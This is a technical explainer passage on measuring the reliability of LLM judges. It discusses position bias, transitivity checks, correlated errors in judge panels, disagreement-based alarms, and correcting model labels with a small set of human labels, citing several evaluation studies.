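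Running a judge again in the same order won't reveal position bias, because a judge that always picked the first output would be perfectly repeatable. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on text. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a reliability above 0.95 across repeated runs. But when outputs were shown in both orders, Qwen picked one position about 69% of the time and Gemini about 63%.

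Transitivity is another check. A judge that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If it prefers C to A, the three verdicts form a cycle, and at least one is wrong, assuming the right ranking has no cycles. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 news articles. For coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed a cycle, against 25% for random verdicts. But 33% to 67% of articles had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the quality being judged, so a judge with a low average can still be inconsistent on particular items. Methods that repair cycles didn't consistently bring the rankings closer to people's.

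A reward model that scores each output separately passes both checks because presentation order can't affect its scores and preferences based on those scores can't form a cycle. A reward model that gave brighter pictures higher scores would pass even if people cared little about brightness. More transitive judges aren't necessarily more accurate. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that pairwise judges became more accurate but less transitive when they wrote out their reasoning.

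### Panels of judges

Two judges that are each 70% accurate disagree on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of pairs if their errors are independent, but never disagree if their errors are identical. A developer who doesn't know how the errors are related therefore can't work out the judges' accuracy from how often they agree.

The Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979, estimates each judge's error rates and the right verdicts together, alternating between the two until the estimates stop changing. It assumes that judges' mistakes are independent given the right verdict, so one judge's mistake doesn't change the chance that another judge makes the same one.

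Three pairwise judges are enough to show how this works. Suppose they are equally accurate, with accuracy p, and err equally often whichever output is right. If their errors are independent, any two agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which rearranges to:

(2p − 1)² = 2 × agreement − 1

With 58% agreement, the right-hand side is 0.16, so 2p − 1 is 0.4 and p is 70%. An accuracy of 30% would fit equally well, so the estimate also depends on assuming that the judges do better than chance. If all three judges are wrong together on 25% of pairs and each is wrong alone on another 5%, each is still 70% accurate, but any two agree on 90% of pairs and the formula gives an accuracy of about 95%.

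Real judges share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, with the majority of 100 people as the standard. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.39. A common formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

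For k = 9, the result is about 2.2. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected from independent judges. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Across four datasets, Dawid-Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the accuracy of the actual vote and that expected from independent judges.

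Stronger models still tend to make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on text preferences. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

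Both studies used only text. In a new medium, judges built on the same encoder would also all miss what that encoder fails to capture. Agreement can rise while accuracy stays the same or falls, as it did among the judges of tool calls when they were no longer given the reference plan.

### Alarms based on disagreement

Disagreement between two judges is more informative than agreement. When they choose different outputs, one of them must be wrong, so their error rates add up to at least the share of pairs on which they disagree. If they disagree on 42% of pairs, at least one judge is no more than 79% accurate and would fail an 80% accuracy requirement.

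*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to verdicts with more than two options. The method considers every way the correct answers could be split among the options and checks whether all the judges could meet the required accuracy. If no split allows this, it raises an alarm. It makes no assumption about how the judges' errors are related and in principle never raises a false alarm. But it can't identify the failing judge and, like agreement-on-the-line, can't detect a mistake that all the judges share.

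The paper's worked example appears to contain a mistake, though the general method doesn't depend on it. Two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers. One chose the first answer 5 times, the second 10 times and a tie 10 times, while the other's counts were 4, 18 and 3. The paper concludes that they can't both be more than 50% accurate on each kind of verdict. But they could be if the correct verdicts were 7 firsts, 13 seconds and 5 ties. The first grader could then have got 5, 10 and 5 of these right, and the second 4, 13 and 3, which is more than half of each kind.

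### What 200 labels can add

For a random sample of n labelled pairs, the standard error of a measured accuracy a is √(a(1 − a)/n). With 200 labels and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 69% to 81%. This interval is narrower than most of the label-free limits above, and it doesn't depend on captions, planted errors or independent judges.

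Labelling time depends on the medium. One person working at the pace of the listeners in the earlier speech study could judge 200 pairs in about seven and a half hours. Labelling 200 computer-use trajectories at the pace of OSReward's annotators would take nearly 160 hours.

Disagreement among people also lowers a judge's measured accuracy. If 15% of labels are wrong at random, a perfect judge scores only 85%, and a judge that scores 75% is actually about 86% accurate. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a judge with a *held-out human* by measuring how well each agrees with the combined verdict of the other raters. On three software engineering benchmarks, the best judges from the original studies agreed with people less than a held-out human did. Judges seemed to do better than people on some disputed items, but on code summaries a human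 rater put in the judge's place gained a similar advantage, so the advantage came from how the researchers had selected the items.

*Prediction-powered inference* gets a more precise estimate from a small set of human labels by adding labels from a model and using the human labels to correct the model's bias. Suppose a developer wants to know a judge's accuracy on images and uses a stronger model to label 10,000 pairs. The judge agrees with that model on 82% of them. On 200 pairs that people have also labelled, the judge agrees with the model on 83% and with people on 76%. The model's labels overstate the judge's accuracy by 7 points on those 200 pairs, so the corrected estimate is 82 − 7 = 75%.

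If the stronger model is wrong on 10% of the labelled pairs, the standard error falls from about 3.0 points to 2.2, as if the developer had nearly twice as many human labels. If it is wrong on 30%, the standard error rises to almost 4 points, and the developer would do better to use the human labels alone. The correction removes the bias in either case if people labelled a random sample of the same pairs. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half when the model supplying the labels is no more capable than the one under evaluation.
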